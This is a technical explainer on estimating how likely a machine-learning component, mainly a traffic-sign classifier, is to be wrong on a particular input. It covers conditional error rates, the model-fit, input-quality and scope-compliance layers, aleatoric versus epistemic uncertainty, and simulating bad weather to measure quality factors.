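# Estimating how likely a machine-learning component is to be wrong on one particular input

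## What does a test error rate say about one particular input?

A data-driven component is a part of a software system whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data instead of from written rules. The module that reads traffic signs in a car is one, and so is a program that looks for disease in a retinal scan. An algorithm learns the features of a stop sign from examples, without a programmer listing them. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning*, concludes from this that developers can only partly specify what such a component should do, and cannot assure that it will behave as expected in every case. Some of its answers will be wrong, and the surrounding system has to cope with them.

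Developers usually release a component with one error rate, measured on test data. The risk of error on a single input can be much higher or lower, and several families of methods try to estimate it. One family measures the quality of the current input, for example whether rain or a dirty lens has degraded it, and looks up how reliable the model was on inputs of that quality. Its best-developed form is the uncertainty wrapper, a separate module that researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, put around an unchanged model.

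### Scope, data and the kind of error

A model's outcome is what it returns for one input, such as the class label "stop sign" or a box around a pedestrian. An error rate is the share of outcomes that are wrong, so measuring it requires first deciding which inputs count. A component's target application scope is the set of situations for which developers intend it. Kläs treats the scope as a statistical population limited in time, place and subject matter, such as all valid traffic signs erected in Germany, as passenger cars perceived them in 2016. In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) chose a scope for pedestrian detection that covers a vehicle in a German urban environment, in a wide variety of weather, with pedestrians no more than 25 metres away. An error rate for that scope provides no information about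 how likely the component is to be wrong on a pedestrian 60 metres away.

Developers need three separate sets of labelled examples. The model learns from the training data and will usually do better on those examples than on new ones, so an error rate computed on them tends to be too low. Developers keep the calibration data out of training and use the error rates measured on them as the basis for later estimates. They use the test data for the final check.

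Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) illustrate what this takes in practice in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. They started with 1,307 series of photographs, each taken as a car approached one sign, and put 522 series into training, 392 into calibration and 392 into testing. They kept each series within one set because pictures of the same sign taken a moment apart are nearly identical. They then added artificial rain, haze, darkness, dirt and other defects. The training images received each defect at low, medium and high intensity. For calibration and testing, the researchers drew combinations of defects from 2.7 million realistic settings built from German weather records and street locations. Training data can contain as much bad weather as is useful for learning, but the calibration and test data have to contain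 it about as often as the scope does, as the arithmetic below shows.

From here on, uncertainty means the probability that a given outcome is wrong in a stated way. Groß and colleagues point out that nobody can interpret an uncertainty figure without knowing which failure it refers to. They use a simple definition of failure, which is that the label differs from the sign's actual class. The choice is less obvious for pedestrian detection. Gerber and colleagues accepted a detection as correct if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box was at least a quarter of the area the two covered together. A stricter cut-off would turn some of those correct detections into errors and raise the error rate, even though the detector had not changed.

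A change in conditions can even increase one kind of error while reducing another, so whether it makes a system less reliable depends on the kind of error. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports on a sign-recognition system running on embedded hardware in a vehicle. In rain, its detection score fell to 61.2%, but its classification recall (the share of signs of a given kind that receive the right label) rose slightly, to 72.7%, because the software keeps a label once it has stabilised.

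### An average over conditions

Suppose that a traffic-sign classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 test images, an error rate of 2%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is ordinary. Someone then sorts the images by weather and light:

| Condition | Images | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 45 | 0.5% |
| Rainy | 800 | 60 | 7.5% |
| Rainy and dark | 200 | 95 | 47.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |

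The figures in the first three rows are conditional error rates, each computed only among images that share a condition. The overall rate is their average, with each condition weighted by its share of the test set:

0.90 × 0.5% + 0.08 × 7.5% + 0.02 × 47.5% = 0.45% + 0.60% + 0.95% = 2.0%

None of the three conditions has an error rate close to the overall 2%. The error rate is almost 24 times the overall rate for rainy night images and a quarter of it for clear images. Nearly half of all the errors come from 2% of the images.

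The 2% figure alone cannot help a car decide which signs to act on. If its designers allow it to act only when the risk of error is below 1%, the car never acts, even though the risk is only 0.5% for nine images in ten. If they set the limit at 5%, the car always acts, even on the rainy night images, which the classifier gets wrong almost half the time.

The overall error rate weights each condition by its share of the test set, and those shares may differ on the road. Suppose the same classifier runs during a wet November in which 70% of images are clear, 20% rainy and 10% rainy and dark. Out of 10,000 images, it now gets 35 clear ones, 150 rainy ones and 475 rainy dark ones wrong, for a total of 660 errors, or 6.6%. The overall rate has more than tripled although the rate in each condition is unchanged, and an engineer who watched only the overall rate would probably suspect a fault in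 the model. Conversely, adding another 10,000 clear images to the original test set would lower the overall rate to 1.25% without making the classifier any better on rainy nights.

The main reason to collect conditional error rates is that they stay more accurate than the total rate when the mix of conditions changes. This holds only while each condition keeps its meaning. If "rainy" meant drizzle in the test set and means downpours in November, the 7.5% will be wrong too.

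*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) contains a real example of the same arithmetic. Its system had an error rate of 21.0% on handwritten characters when it had to tell apart 52 upper- and lower-case letters. Adding the ten digits lowered the rate to 11.6%, even though the system then had 62 classes to tell apart. The rate fell because the enlarged test set held 58,000 digits, of which the system got about 3% wrong, and only 24,000 letters, of which it got about 33% wrong. The easy digits lowered the average without making the system more accurate on letters.

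### The 0.54% figure

In 2018, Kläs and Vollmer used an error rate from the same paper to argue for situation-specific estimates. Cireşan and colleagues had averaged the predictions of 25 networks on a benchmark of German traffic signs and got 68 of 12,569 test images wrong, or 0.54%. People made about twice as many errors. Kläs and Vollmer called the accuracy excellent but argued that the figure was still too coarse for a safety function. They wrote that the model is 0.54% uncertain on average, but that fog, backlight or dirt on the lens may change the risk in a particular situation. They added that a car that ignores one stop sign in two hundred might not count as safe enough.

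That argument was conceptual and gave no error rates by condition. The stop-sign remark also goes somewhat beyond what the benchmark measured. Cireşan and colleagues cropped every image to the sign, so their system could not overlook one. The 0.54% is also an average over 43 kinds of sign, so it does not give the error rate for stop signs.

The 2012 results themselves support the point better. Cireşan and colleagues ranked the test images by the networks' confidence in their answers. Setting aside the least confident 1%, about 126 images, lowered the error rate on the rest to 0.24%, so the networks had misclassified roughly 38 of those 126, or about 30%. Setting aside 6.67% left a single error, so the error rate was about 8% on those 840 or so images and below 0.01% on the other 11,700 or so. These figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose the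 cut-offs using the same images on which they report the result, and a network's own confidence is an imperfect measure of risk. Even so, the overall error rate of 0.54% was a poor estimate of the risk of error for nearly all of the images.

In *Reliable Traffic Sign Recognition*, Atif, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) write that deep networks now classify most traffic signs correctly, but that the few remaining misclassifications are still a severe safety hazard. The causes they identify include low-quality images, adverse conditions, flaws in training and deliberate attacks.

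### A current system, overall and by condition

*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial detector from the chip maker Qualcomm that combines a camera with lidar, a laser scanner. Across 221,068 recorded driving sequences, the system missed 0.49% of the signs that human annotators confirmed. It missed 0.32% in urban sequences, 0.66% in rural ones and 1.16% on highways, so it was more than twice as likely to miss a highway sign as an average one. Fog had the highest miss rate of any weather condition, at 0.72%.

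Surprisingly, the system missed a smaller share of signs at night (0.17%) than by day (0.67%), and a smaller share in heavy snow (0.27%) than in clear weather (0.52%). Lazar and colleagues offer two plausible reasons for the night figure. Signs have a reflective coating that stands out under headlights, and cars drive more slowly at night, so each sign appears in more frames. Slower driving would also explain the snow result. The researchers warn that annotators find distant signs harder to verify in the dark, so they regard the night figure as a lower bound.

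*SafeStudent Driving* (2026) found the reverse with a much simpler system, which detects signs and then reads the speed limit off them. The system was correct 83.25% of the time on average across 12 driving clips, scoring 71% to 78% on the night clips and up to 93% on the day clips. At night it often found the sign but failed to read the number. The causes included headlight glare and the sign's reflective material, a property that probably helps the Qualcomm detector. Twelve clips is a small sample, but the contrast shows that darkness has no fixed effect on sign recognition, so developers have to measure its effect for their own component and their own definition of error.

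Weighting Qualcomm's rates for the three road types by their numbers of sequences gives an overall rate of about 0.64%, well above the published 0.49%. The published rate is probably lower because it counts signs. Lazar and colleagues note that urban scenes contain more objects than rural and highway scenes, so the low urban rate carries more weight in a count of signs than in a count of sequences. Both averages are legitimate, but a passenger who wants to know how often something goes wrong on a stretch of highway needs the highway rate.

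Rare inputs have little effect on an average error rate. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark with 233,611 test images in 454 categories, some of which have fewer than 50 test images. If a model went from getting every image right in a category of 49 to getting every one wrong, its overall error rate would rise by about 0.02 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues therefore test rare signs separately. They also run separate tests on very small images and on regions they left out of the training data.

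### One case as a member of a group

A conditional error rate is a better estimate for a single input than the average rate, but it still describes a group. The classifier's answer for one rainy night image is either right or wrong. The 47.5% rate means that the classifier mislabels about 95 in 200 such images.

Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, use retina scans to explain calibration. If a system is well calibrated, eight in ten of the scans to which it gives an 80% chance of disease come from diseased eyes. This describes the scans as a group, but the probability is still useful for an individual patient. A doctor would probably order different tests after a 0.1% result than after a 30% result, even though disease is unlikely in both cases.

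A single case therefore cannot show whether an estimate is right. If the estimated risk of error is 47.5% and the label turns out to be correct, the estimate may have been perfect or useless. Kläs makes the general point that, although one can check a single outcome, uncertainty estimates can only be checked in sets, by comparing them with the errors that occurred.

The same image can also have several correct estimates, one for each group it belongs to. In the invented test set, the rainy night image belongs to the group of all images, which has an error rate of 2%. It also belongs to the group of all rainy images, where the rate is 155 in 1,000, or 15.5%, and to the group of rainy and dark images, where it is 47.5%. A component with no sensor for rain or light can use only the 2% estimate, while one with only a rain sensor can use the 15.5% estimate. The 47.5% estimate is the most informative,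 but it requires measuring both rain and light.

The rainy night images can be divided further. Suppose the sign was near in 100 of the 200 images and far away in the other 100, and the component made 15 errors on the near signs and 80 on the far ones. Like the 2%, the 47.5% is then an average over two quite different risks, which a component that also measures distance could separate. But each further split leaves fewer labelled images per group. With ten images in a group, one error more or less moves the rate by ten percentage points, which is why careful methods report an upper bound on a group's error rate instead of the observed rate alone. How specific an estimate can be therefore depends on what the component can measure about its input and how many labelled cases of that kind its developers have collected.

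## Can error caused by a poor input be told apart from error caused by the model?

The invented traffic-sign classifier gets 47.5% of rainy night images wrong. Its developers could fit a better camera or train the model on more rainy night images. Before choosing, they would like to know how much of the error comes from the images and how much from the model.

In 2018, Kläs and Vollmer proposed sorting the causes of wrong outcomes into three classes, which they draw as the layers of an onion. The core is model fit. Any trained model only approximates the real relationship between inputs and answers, because it has a limited number of parameters, input variables and training examples. The next layer is data quality, which covers the added uncertainty when the current input is worse than the data used to test the model, for example because of fog or a damaged lens. The outer layer is scope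 compliance, which concerns whether the model is being used in the conditions it was built and tested for. A classifier built for German road signs may be running in a country with different signs, or its developers may have collected all their images between May and October and never tested it on signs half covered in snow.

Kläs and Vollmer objected that some earlier classifications of uncertainty had blurred boundaries, that others distinguished things nobody can measure in an ordinary project, and that others had no consequences for building and testing a model. They wanted each class to have its own countermeasure.

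Later papers from the same institute call the middle layer "input quality". The new name is clearer because the layer concerns the input the component is processing now, not the data it was trained on. The older name still appears in places, including *Artificial Intelligence*, a Fraunhofer IESE web page for industry.

### A baseline and an increase

Developers often clean their data before training, for instance by removing images that are very dark, backlit or blurred. Kläs and Vollmer measure model-fit uncertainty as the error rate on cleaned data that the model has not seen. They regard this figure as an approximate lower limit on the uncertainty in real use. Kläs attributes to data quality the difference between that figure and the error actually observed in a test situation. If e₀ is the error rate on good inputs and e(q) is the error rate on inputs of quality q, then

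e(q) = e₀ + [e(q) − e₀]

where e₀ is the model-fit part and the bracket is the input-quality part. With clear images as the standard of good quality, the invented classifier's error rates split as follows:

| Condition | Error rate | Model fit | Input quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 0 points |
| Rainy | 7.5% | 0.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Rainy and dark | 47.5% | 0.5 points | 47.0 points |
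| All | 2.0% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |

The subtraction applies to groups of images and does not show whether the input or the model caused an individual error. At its clear-weather error rate, the classifier would have made one error on the 200 rainy night images, but it made 95. Nobody can tell which of those 95 errors would have happened anyway.

The calculation also assumes that the rainy night images differ from the clear ones only in rain and darkness. If the test cars drove mostly on highways at night and mostly through towns by day, some of the 47 points would be due to small, distant signs. Artificial defects, like those Groß and colleagues added to their photographs, allow a fairer comparison because developers can test the same picture with and without rain. But developers must then assume that the artificial rain affects the model as real rain would.

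The increase in error can be negative. The Qualcomm detector missed 0.67% of signs by day and 0.17% at night, so with daylight as the baseline, its input-quality uncertainty at night would be −0.5 percentage points.

### Two meanings of model fit

The meaning of "model-fit uncertainty" has changed since 2018. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, a study of models that classify blood cells, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) write that the overall error rate on a test set takes only model-fit uncertainty into account. Elsewhere they equate a model's error rate with its model-fit uncertainty.

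On that usage, the sign classifier's model-fit uncertainty is 2.0% instead of 0.5%. The increase on rainy night images is 45.5 points, the increase on rainy images is 5.5 points, and clear images get a reduction of 1.5 points. Weighted by their shares of the test set, these adjustments cancel out:

0.90 × (−1.5) + 0.08 × 5.5 + 0.02 × 45.5 = −1.35 + 0.44 + 0.91 = 0

Input quality then affects only how the total is distributed among the cases, not the total itself. The change of meaning matters most when conditions change. When the classifier's overall error rate rose to 6.6% in the wet November, its model-fit uncertainty would also have risen to 6.6%, even though the model had not changed. Under the 2018 definition, it would have stayed at 0.5%.

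The newer usage may suit blood cells better, since they have no obvious counterpart to clear weather. One quality factor in that study is how densely other cells cluster around a given cell's measured values. This seems to reflect how typical the cell is more than how well the instrument measured it.

Model-fit uncertainty is also defined by its cause. Groß and colleagues attribute it to inherent limitations of the model, such as too little training data. The next example shows that neither subtraction measures this. From here on, model-fit uncertainty has its 2018 meaning, which is the error rate on good inputs of the kind the model was built for. Input-quality uncertainty is the increase above that rate.

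### What retraining does to the split

According to Gerber and colleagues, the three layers can be separated mathematically. Kläs and Sembach worked out the mathematics in 2019, in the paper that introduced the uncertainty wrapper. A subtraction always produces two numbers, but those numbers do not necessarily correspond to two causes.

Suppose the developers retrain the classifier on many more rainy images. Its error rate in rain falls from 7.5% to 3.75%, and its error rate on clear images stays at 0.5%. Input-quality uncertainty in rain therefore falls from 7 percentage points to 3.25, even though the camera, the rain and the test images are the same. More than half of the uncertainty originally attributed to the input was due to a gap in the model's training.

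Improving the model can also increase the uncertainty attributed to the input. If the developers halve the error rate on clear images from 0.5% to 0.25% and the rate in rain stays at 7.5%, input-quality uncertainty in rain rises from 7 percentage points to 7.25.

Dividing the errors by remedy does not work either. Replacing every rainy image with a clear one would remove 7 of the 7.5 points, and retraining would remove 3.75. These add up to 10.75 points, more than the total, because many of the errors occur only when the image is wet and the model was trained on few wet images, so fixing either problem prevents them. There is no uniquely correct way to divide such errors between the two causes.

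The split also depends on the choice of baseline. If the developers counted rain in daylight as good quality, the baseline would be 105 errors in 9,800 images, or about 1.1%. The increase for rainy night images would then fall only slightly, from 47.0 points to 46.4. For clear images, the input-quality part would change from zero to minus 0.6 points, which is about as large as their whole error rate. The split is therefore more informative about large increases than about small ones. It describes one model relative to one standard of good quality and does not establish what caused the errors.

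### What engineers can still learn from it

Kläs and Vollmer could reply that they never needed to establish what caused an error. They distinguish the three types because each calls for different measurements and countermeasures, and this reason mostly still holds in the retraining example.

In the invented test set, 1.5 of the 2.0 points lie above the baseline, so about 150 of the 200 errors would disappear if every image were as good as a clear one. A better camera, a heated lens or stronger headlights could remove roughly that many errors at most with this model, and engineers can weigh that reduction against the cost of the equipment.

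It is much less informative about the model. Retraining could remove more than the 0.5 points of model-fit uncertainty, since it may also reduce the errors in rain. To find out, developers have to retrain on more rainy images and measure again. An easier check is to show the misclassified images to people. If people can read most of the signs, the images still contain the necessary information and a better model might use it. If nobody can read them, a better sensor is more promising.

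The risk estimate for a single image does not depend on how engineers divide the error between the image and the model. For a car that encounters a sign on a rainy night, the relevant estimate is 47.5%, whether the engineers attribute 47 points of it to the image or 20. The classification is useful mainly because it leads them to measure rain and light.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Most research on uncertainty in machine learning instead distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned or its developers know. Researchers often say that more data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

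*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y|x), the variance of the true answer Y among cases with the same input x. It classes everything else that makes a prediction uncertain as epistemic.

In practice, researchers usually estimate the two parts by comparing several plausible models, for example five networks trained from different random starting points. They use entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

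entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement between the models

They read the first term on the right as aleatoric and the disagreement as epistemic. Suppose two networks each give a 50% chance to "stop" and a 50% chance to "yield". The averaged prediction and each network's own prediction all have one bit of entropy, so the disagreement is zero and the formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric. Now suppose one network is certain of "stop" and the other of "yield". The average is again 50–50 and has one bit of entropy, but each network's own prediction has zero entropy, so the formula counts the whole bit as epistemic.

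One might expect aleatoric uncertainty to match input quality and epistemic uncertainty to match model fit. The two distinctions actually cross, and all four combinations occur:

| | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Good input | A sharp retinal scan of a disease that has left no visible trace yet | A sharp photograph of a sign that hardly occurs in the training data |
| Poor input | A photograph so blurred that the sign could be a 30 or an 80 | A rainy photograph that a person can read but a model trained in dry weather cannot |

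Kläs implicitly accepts the top row. He notes that a model's error on new data consists of bias, variance and an irreducible part, so model-fit uncertainty includes some error that training cannot remove.

The blurred sign is an instance of what Gruber and colleagues call errors in X. Let Z be the scene as it really is and X the imperfect picture of it. If the picture has no influence on the true answer beyond what the scene determines, then

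Var(Y|x) = E[Var(Y|Z) | x] + Var(E[Y|Z] | x)

The first term is the randomness that would remain with a perfect view of the scene. The second term arises because different scenes could have produced the same picture. For a speed-limit sign, the first term is zero because the scene determines what the sign says. If the blurred picture is equally likely to show a 30 or an 80, and Y is 0 for one and 1 for the other, the second term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, its largest possible value.

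A poor input, such as a blurred image, increases aleatoric uncertainty. This kind of uncertainty is often called irreducible, but a sharper lens would reduce it. Gruber and colleagues conclude that "irreducible" is misleading unless one specifies what may change. Collecting better or additional measurements reduces aleatoric uncertainty, while collecting more examples of the same quality does not.

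### Criticism of the two-part split

Gruber and colleagues go further and argue that a simple division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fails. The roll of a fair die looks purely random, but someone who could measure its starting position and every movement could predict the result. What counts as aleatoric therefore depends on the available data and the model. If the invented classifier has no rain sensor, for example, some of the variation that a rain sensor would explain counts as chance.

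They also object that the two parts do not simply add up, even in linear regression. The half-width of a regression's prediction interval is proportional to σ√(1 + h), where σ is the noise in the data, the 1 represents noise in the new case, and h represents uncertainty about the fitted line. If σ = 1 and h = 0.44, the noise alone gives 1.0 and the uncertainty about the line alone gives about 0.66, but together they give 1.2, not 1.66. The squared quantities do add up, which weakens this objection. The more serious difficulty is that σ multiplies both terms, so noisier data also increase the epistemic part.

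Researchers disagree about what "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mean. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two possible models, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if defined as the number of models still plausible. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, find that each word is used for several distinct mathematical quantities. They propose starting from the decision at hand, defining uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action, and then asking how much new data would be expected to lower it.

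Experiments also cast doubt on whether the two kinds of error can be separated. According to the ICLR post, Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods and found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the methods' aleatoric and epistemic estimates. When two estimates rank inputs almost identically, a developer can hardly use them to decide whether to change the sensor or the model.

High correlation is not conclusive, however, because the two kinds of uncertainty may actually occur together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) therefore uses a stricter test, which requires each estimate to track the true value of its own kind of uncertainty and not respond to the other kind. The result depended heavily on how the model had been trained. The correlation between the epistemic estimate and the true aleatoric uncertainty was 0.985 for a pretrained model and 0.312 for a model trained from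 scratch.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Wizgall and colleagues took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated artificial answers from known random processes, so that they could calculate the true uncertainty of each kind. They tested 17 methods across 312 tasks. The methods' estimates had average rank correlations with the true values of 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, but only 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. On one common definition, the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties had a correlation of 0.42 with each other. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the estimates are less entangled than suggested by earlier work from Mucsányi, who is also a co-author of the new study.

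Wizgall and colleagues also found that most methods track the spread of plausible answers better than the full epistemic risk, which includes the predictor's bias. A model that is too simple can be wrong in the same way every time and still receive a low epistemic estimate. A conditional error rate from labelled cases counts all errors, including these, whatever their cause. The experiments cover only numerical predictions from tabular data, so they don't show how well the methods would work on images of traffic signs.

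Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a third part, domain uncertainty, which separately estimates how likely a given kind of input is to occur at all. They trained five networks on photographs of animals and vehicles, then mixed photographs of house numbers into the test set. The networks did not disagree systematically more about the house numbers than about the familiar kinds of image. Aldomà and colleagues also show that the disagreement term can never exceed the logarithm of the number of networks, about 2.3 bits for five, however strange the input. Domain uncertainty closely resembles the scope-compliance layer of Kläs and Vollmer.

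*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more data from the same source does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, the result most relevant to choosing between retraining and a new sensor. The proof uses a case with two conditions and one hidden fact. In condition A the labels are coin flips unrelated to the hidden fact, and in condition B the label is the hidden fact. All the training data come from A. Under the usual formula, the uncertainty about B is entirely epistemic, yet no number of further examples from A reduces it, and a single example from B removes it completely. Young therefore distinguishes epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would remove, and classes the rest as aleatoric.

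Real conditions are rarely so unrelated. Learning the shape of a stop sign from clear photographs also helps a network in the rain. But Young also analyses mixed data and shows that the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the share from the informative condition. If 2% of images show rainy nights, developers who collect images at random need about fifty for each useful one, so they would do better to photograph signs on rainy nights. If the error rate still does not fall, and people cannot read the signs either, the remaining option is a better sensor.

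## How is the quality of an input measured while the component is running?

A car can apply the 47.5% estimate to an image only if it can detect that the image is rainy and dark. The correct answer isn't available on the road, so the estimate has to use properties the car can measure without it. A quality factor is any such property of an input or its circumstances that may affect the risk of error, such as rainfall, brightness or the distance to the sign.

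### Finding the factors

Developers usually start by listing what could go wrong. Jöckel and Kläs (2019), in *Increasing Trust in Data-Driven Model Validation*, recommend drawing on published research and expert opinion, then ranking the deficits by how often they occur and how much harm they are likely to do. For traffic signs, they grouped the deficits by where they arise:

| Origin | Examples |
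|---|---|
| Surroundings | Darkness, rain, snow, haze, heat shimmer, shadows, objects in front of the sign |
| Sign | Bends, holes, graffiti, stickers, faded colours, dirt, snow |
| Camera | Dirt or steam on the lens, low resolution, noise, motion blur, poor focus, compression errors |

Another systematic approach is to go through a device part by part. *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, by Atif and colleagues, divides a camera into its lens, colour filter, image sensor and processor, and adds the effects of camera failures to traffic-sign images.

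Once a component exists, developers can also find candidate factors by looking for properties that many misclassified images share and correctly classified ones lack. Simulation can produce many records of such errors. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign in 972 scenarios, varying cloud, rain, fog, the position of the sun and how much of the sign was hidden. Conditions that reduced the light, such as fog and a low sun, impaired perception the most.

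A ranking of factors for one model may not hold for another. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, added controlled amounts of fog, darkness, rain and snow to 7,481 road photographs and tested three vehicle detectors on them. The detector that scored highest on the clear photographs scored lowest in a mixture of medium fog and strong darkness. When the researchers used one detector's results to predict in which weather a second would fall below a required score, the predictions were wrong 34.5% of the time, compared with 0.95% when they used the second detector's own results. Developers can reuse a list of factors but have to measure the effects again for each model.

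### Tracing glare to a missed car

A list of deficits doesn't show how they arise or where a sensor could detect them. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) proposes two tree diagrams and a statistical model to fill this gap. SET stands for self, environment and target, meaning the machine, its surroundings and the object it has to perceive. Jöckel and Kläs had already used nearly the same division.

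The first tree lists possible sources of trouble under the three headings, with variables that describe their state. For a car driving towards a low evening sun, the direction and exposure of its camera belong under self, the height of the sun under environment, and the position and colour of an oncoming car under target.

The second tree connects these sources to the error. Its leaves are the sources, its middle nodes are factors such as glare and motion blur, and its root is the task, here detecting the oncoming car. Sunlight enters the lens and saturates part of the image. The car's outline disappears into the white area, and the detector misses it. If the sun had been behind the camera, or the car had been in a different part of the image, the detector might well have found it.

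The statistical model takes the states of the sources, or the strength of the factors, and returns a number such as the probability of detecting the car. In an uncertainty wrapper, this model is a decision tree.

A car can take the measurement at two points in the chain. It can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading, or count the saturated pixels in the image. The calculation doesn't need a usable image, but it gives a false alarm whenever a building blocks the sun. The pixel count depends on the light that reached the camera, but a white lorry may raise it too. Williams presents no experiments, so the framework is mainly useful for checking that a list of factors has no obvious gaps.

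### Sensors, image scores and second models

Cars already have many of the sensors needed to measure input quality. Jöckel and Kläs mention rain and brightness sensors, a thermometer, the speed signal, satellite positioning and online weather reports. Williams adds the state of the camera, such as its exposure time, because a long exposure at high speed makes motion blur likely.

Other factors come from the image. A program can measure its sharpness, contrast or noise without recognising anything in it, and the size of a sign in pixels gives a rough idea of its distance. Where no simple formula exists, developers can train a second model to recognise fog or a dirty lens, but that model will also make errors.

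Factors can also describe the group of inputs that an input belongs to. In their blood-cell study, Jöckel and colleagues used the measured intensities of the markers that identify each cell type, along with factors that depend on the whole blood sample the cell came from. They used different sets of factors for different cell types because the classifiers had different sources of uncertainty.

Measuring the image can warn of likely errors even when a detector finds nothing, which confidence scores can't do. Li and colleagues point out that a missed vehicle has no box around it and therefore no confidence score, but a car can still measure the fog. This is useful because the errors caused by bad weather may be mostly misses. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) compares drone detectors on synthetic scenes that are identical except for the weather. Snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage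 points and fog by 12.7, while the share of detections that were false hardly changed.

### Why low resolution predicts errors

Some of the best quality factors are useless for the component's own task. Kläs gives low resolution as an example. Knowing that an image has low resolution suggests that the model's answer is more likely to be wrong, even though it does not help the model recognise the object.

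Suppose that signs for 30 and 80 are equally common and equally likely to appear in a coarse image. Learning only that an image is coarse leaves the chance of an 80 at 50%. But if the classifier mislabels 2% of sharp images and 20% of coarse ones, the same information raises the estimated risk of error tenfold. With Y for the sign and R for the resolution,

P(Y | R) = P(Y), but P(error | R) ≠ P(error)

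Kläs argues that many training methods discard information about input quality. A variable that does not improve the model's answers only makes the model more sensitive to chance patterns in the training data, so dropping it is sensible if accuracy is the only goal. Many classifiers also scale every image to one fixed size, so the original resolution is lost before the model receives the image. Kläs suggests either building a separate model to estimate uncertainty or training one model to produce both the answer and the uncertainty estimate.

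The argument is weaker for a network trained to output probabilities. Training penalises such a network for being confidently wrong about coarse images, so it may learn to use signs of coarseness that remain in the picture. It still has no access to the rain sensor unless someone connects the sensor to it.

### Adding bad weather to clean images

Developers need labelled images of poor quality to find out how much each factor matters, and few exist. A random sample contains few images taken on rainy nights, and images with a combination of deficits are rarer still. Jöckel and Kläs give the example of a defective headlight together with an oncoming car on high beam.

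Public collections of bad-weather driving photographs are small. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, list one with 101 real photographs of foggy driving and another, DAWN, with 1,027 photographs of fog, rain, snow and sand. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) calls the shortage of labelled images of real fog a significant bottleneck.

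The usual remedy is to add artificial deficits to clean images, which keep their labels. Jöckel, Kläs and Martínez-Fernández (2019), in *Safe Traffic Sign Recognition through Data Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicles Software*, do this by blending colours into the image, pixel by pixel:

new pixel = α × deficit colour + (1 − α) × original pixel

The opacity α lies between 0 and 1. For dirt it follows an irregular random pattern, and for rain it forms streaks whose slant depends on the wind and the direction of travel. The program draws new streaks for every image because a model could otherwise learn to recognise one fixed pattern. For motion blur, the program instead blends the image with a shrunken copy of itself.

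Simulating realistic fog also requires knowing the distance to everything in the picture. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the fraction of light that reaches the camera from an object d metres away is e^(−0.06sd), where s is the intensity of the fog, from 0 to 1. In the densest fog (s = 1), about 22% of the light from an object at 25 metres reaches the camera, and about 5% from one at 50 metres.

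Jöckel and Kläs do not choose the deficits independently of one another, because that would produce impossible weather. They draw a complete situation first:

1. Draw a time, based on when people drive.
2. Draw a location for that time from traffic data and a street map.
3. Draw the weather for that place and time from historical records.
4. Derive the intensity of each deficit. Rainfall, for example, determines the number of streaks.
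5. Add the deficits in order, starting with the sign, then the surroundings, then the camera.
6. Store the image together with the readings the car's sensors would have given.

The order in step 5 matters because deficits interact. A dirty sign reflects less light from the headlights, so the program must account for the dirt before it darkens the scene. Steam on the lens looks darker at night, so the program adds it last.

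Groß and colleagues used this procedure for the photographs described earlier. Their nine deficits were rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, steam on the lens and motion blur. They made 28 versions of each calibration and test series, with each version in a different situation. Within a series the situation stayed the same, except that motion blur and artificial backlight could change between pictures.

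### Even coverage and real frequencies

Severe conditions are far more common in the training images of Groß and colleagues than on German roads. This is acceptable because the images are used only to find the boundaries between regions, the groups of inputs that share one estimate, and the estimates come from the calibration data. Developers need plenty of images on both sides of a given level of rain to discover that errors rise sharply above it.

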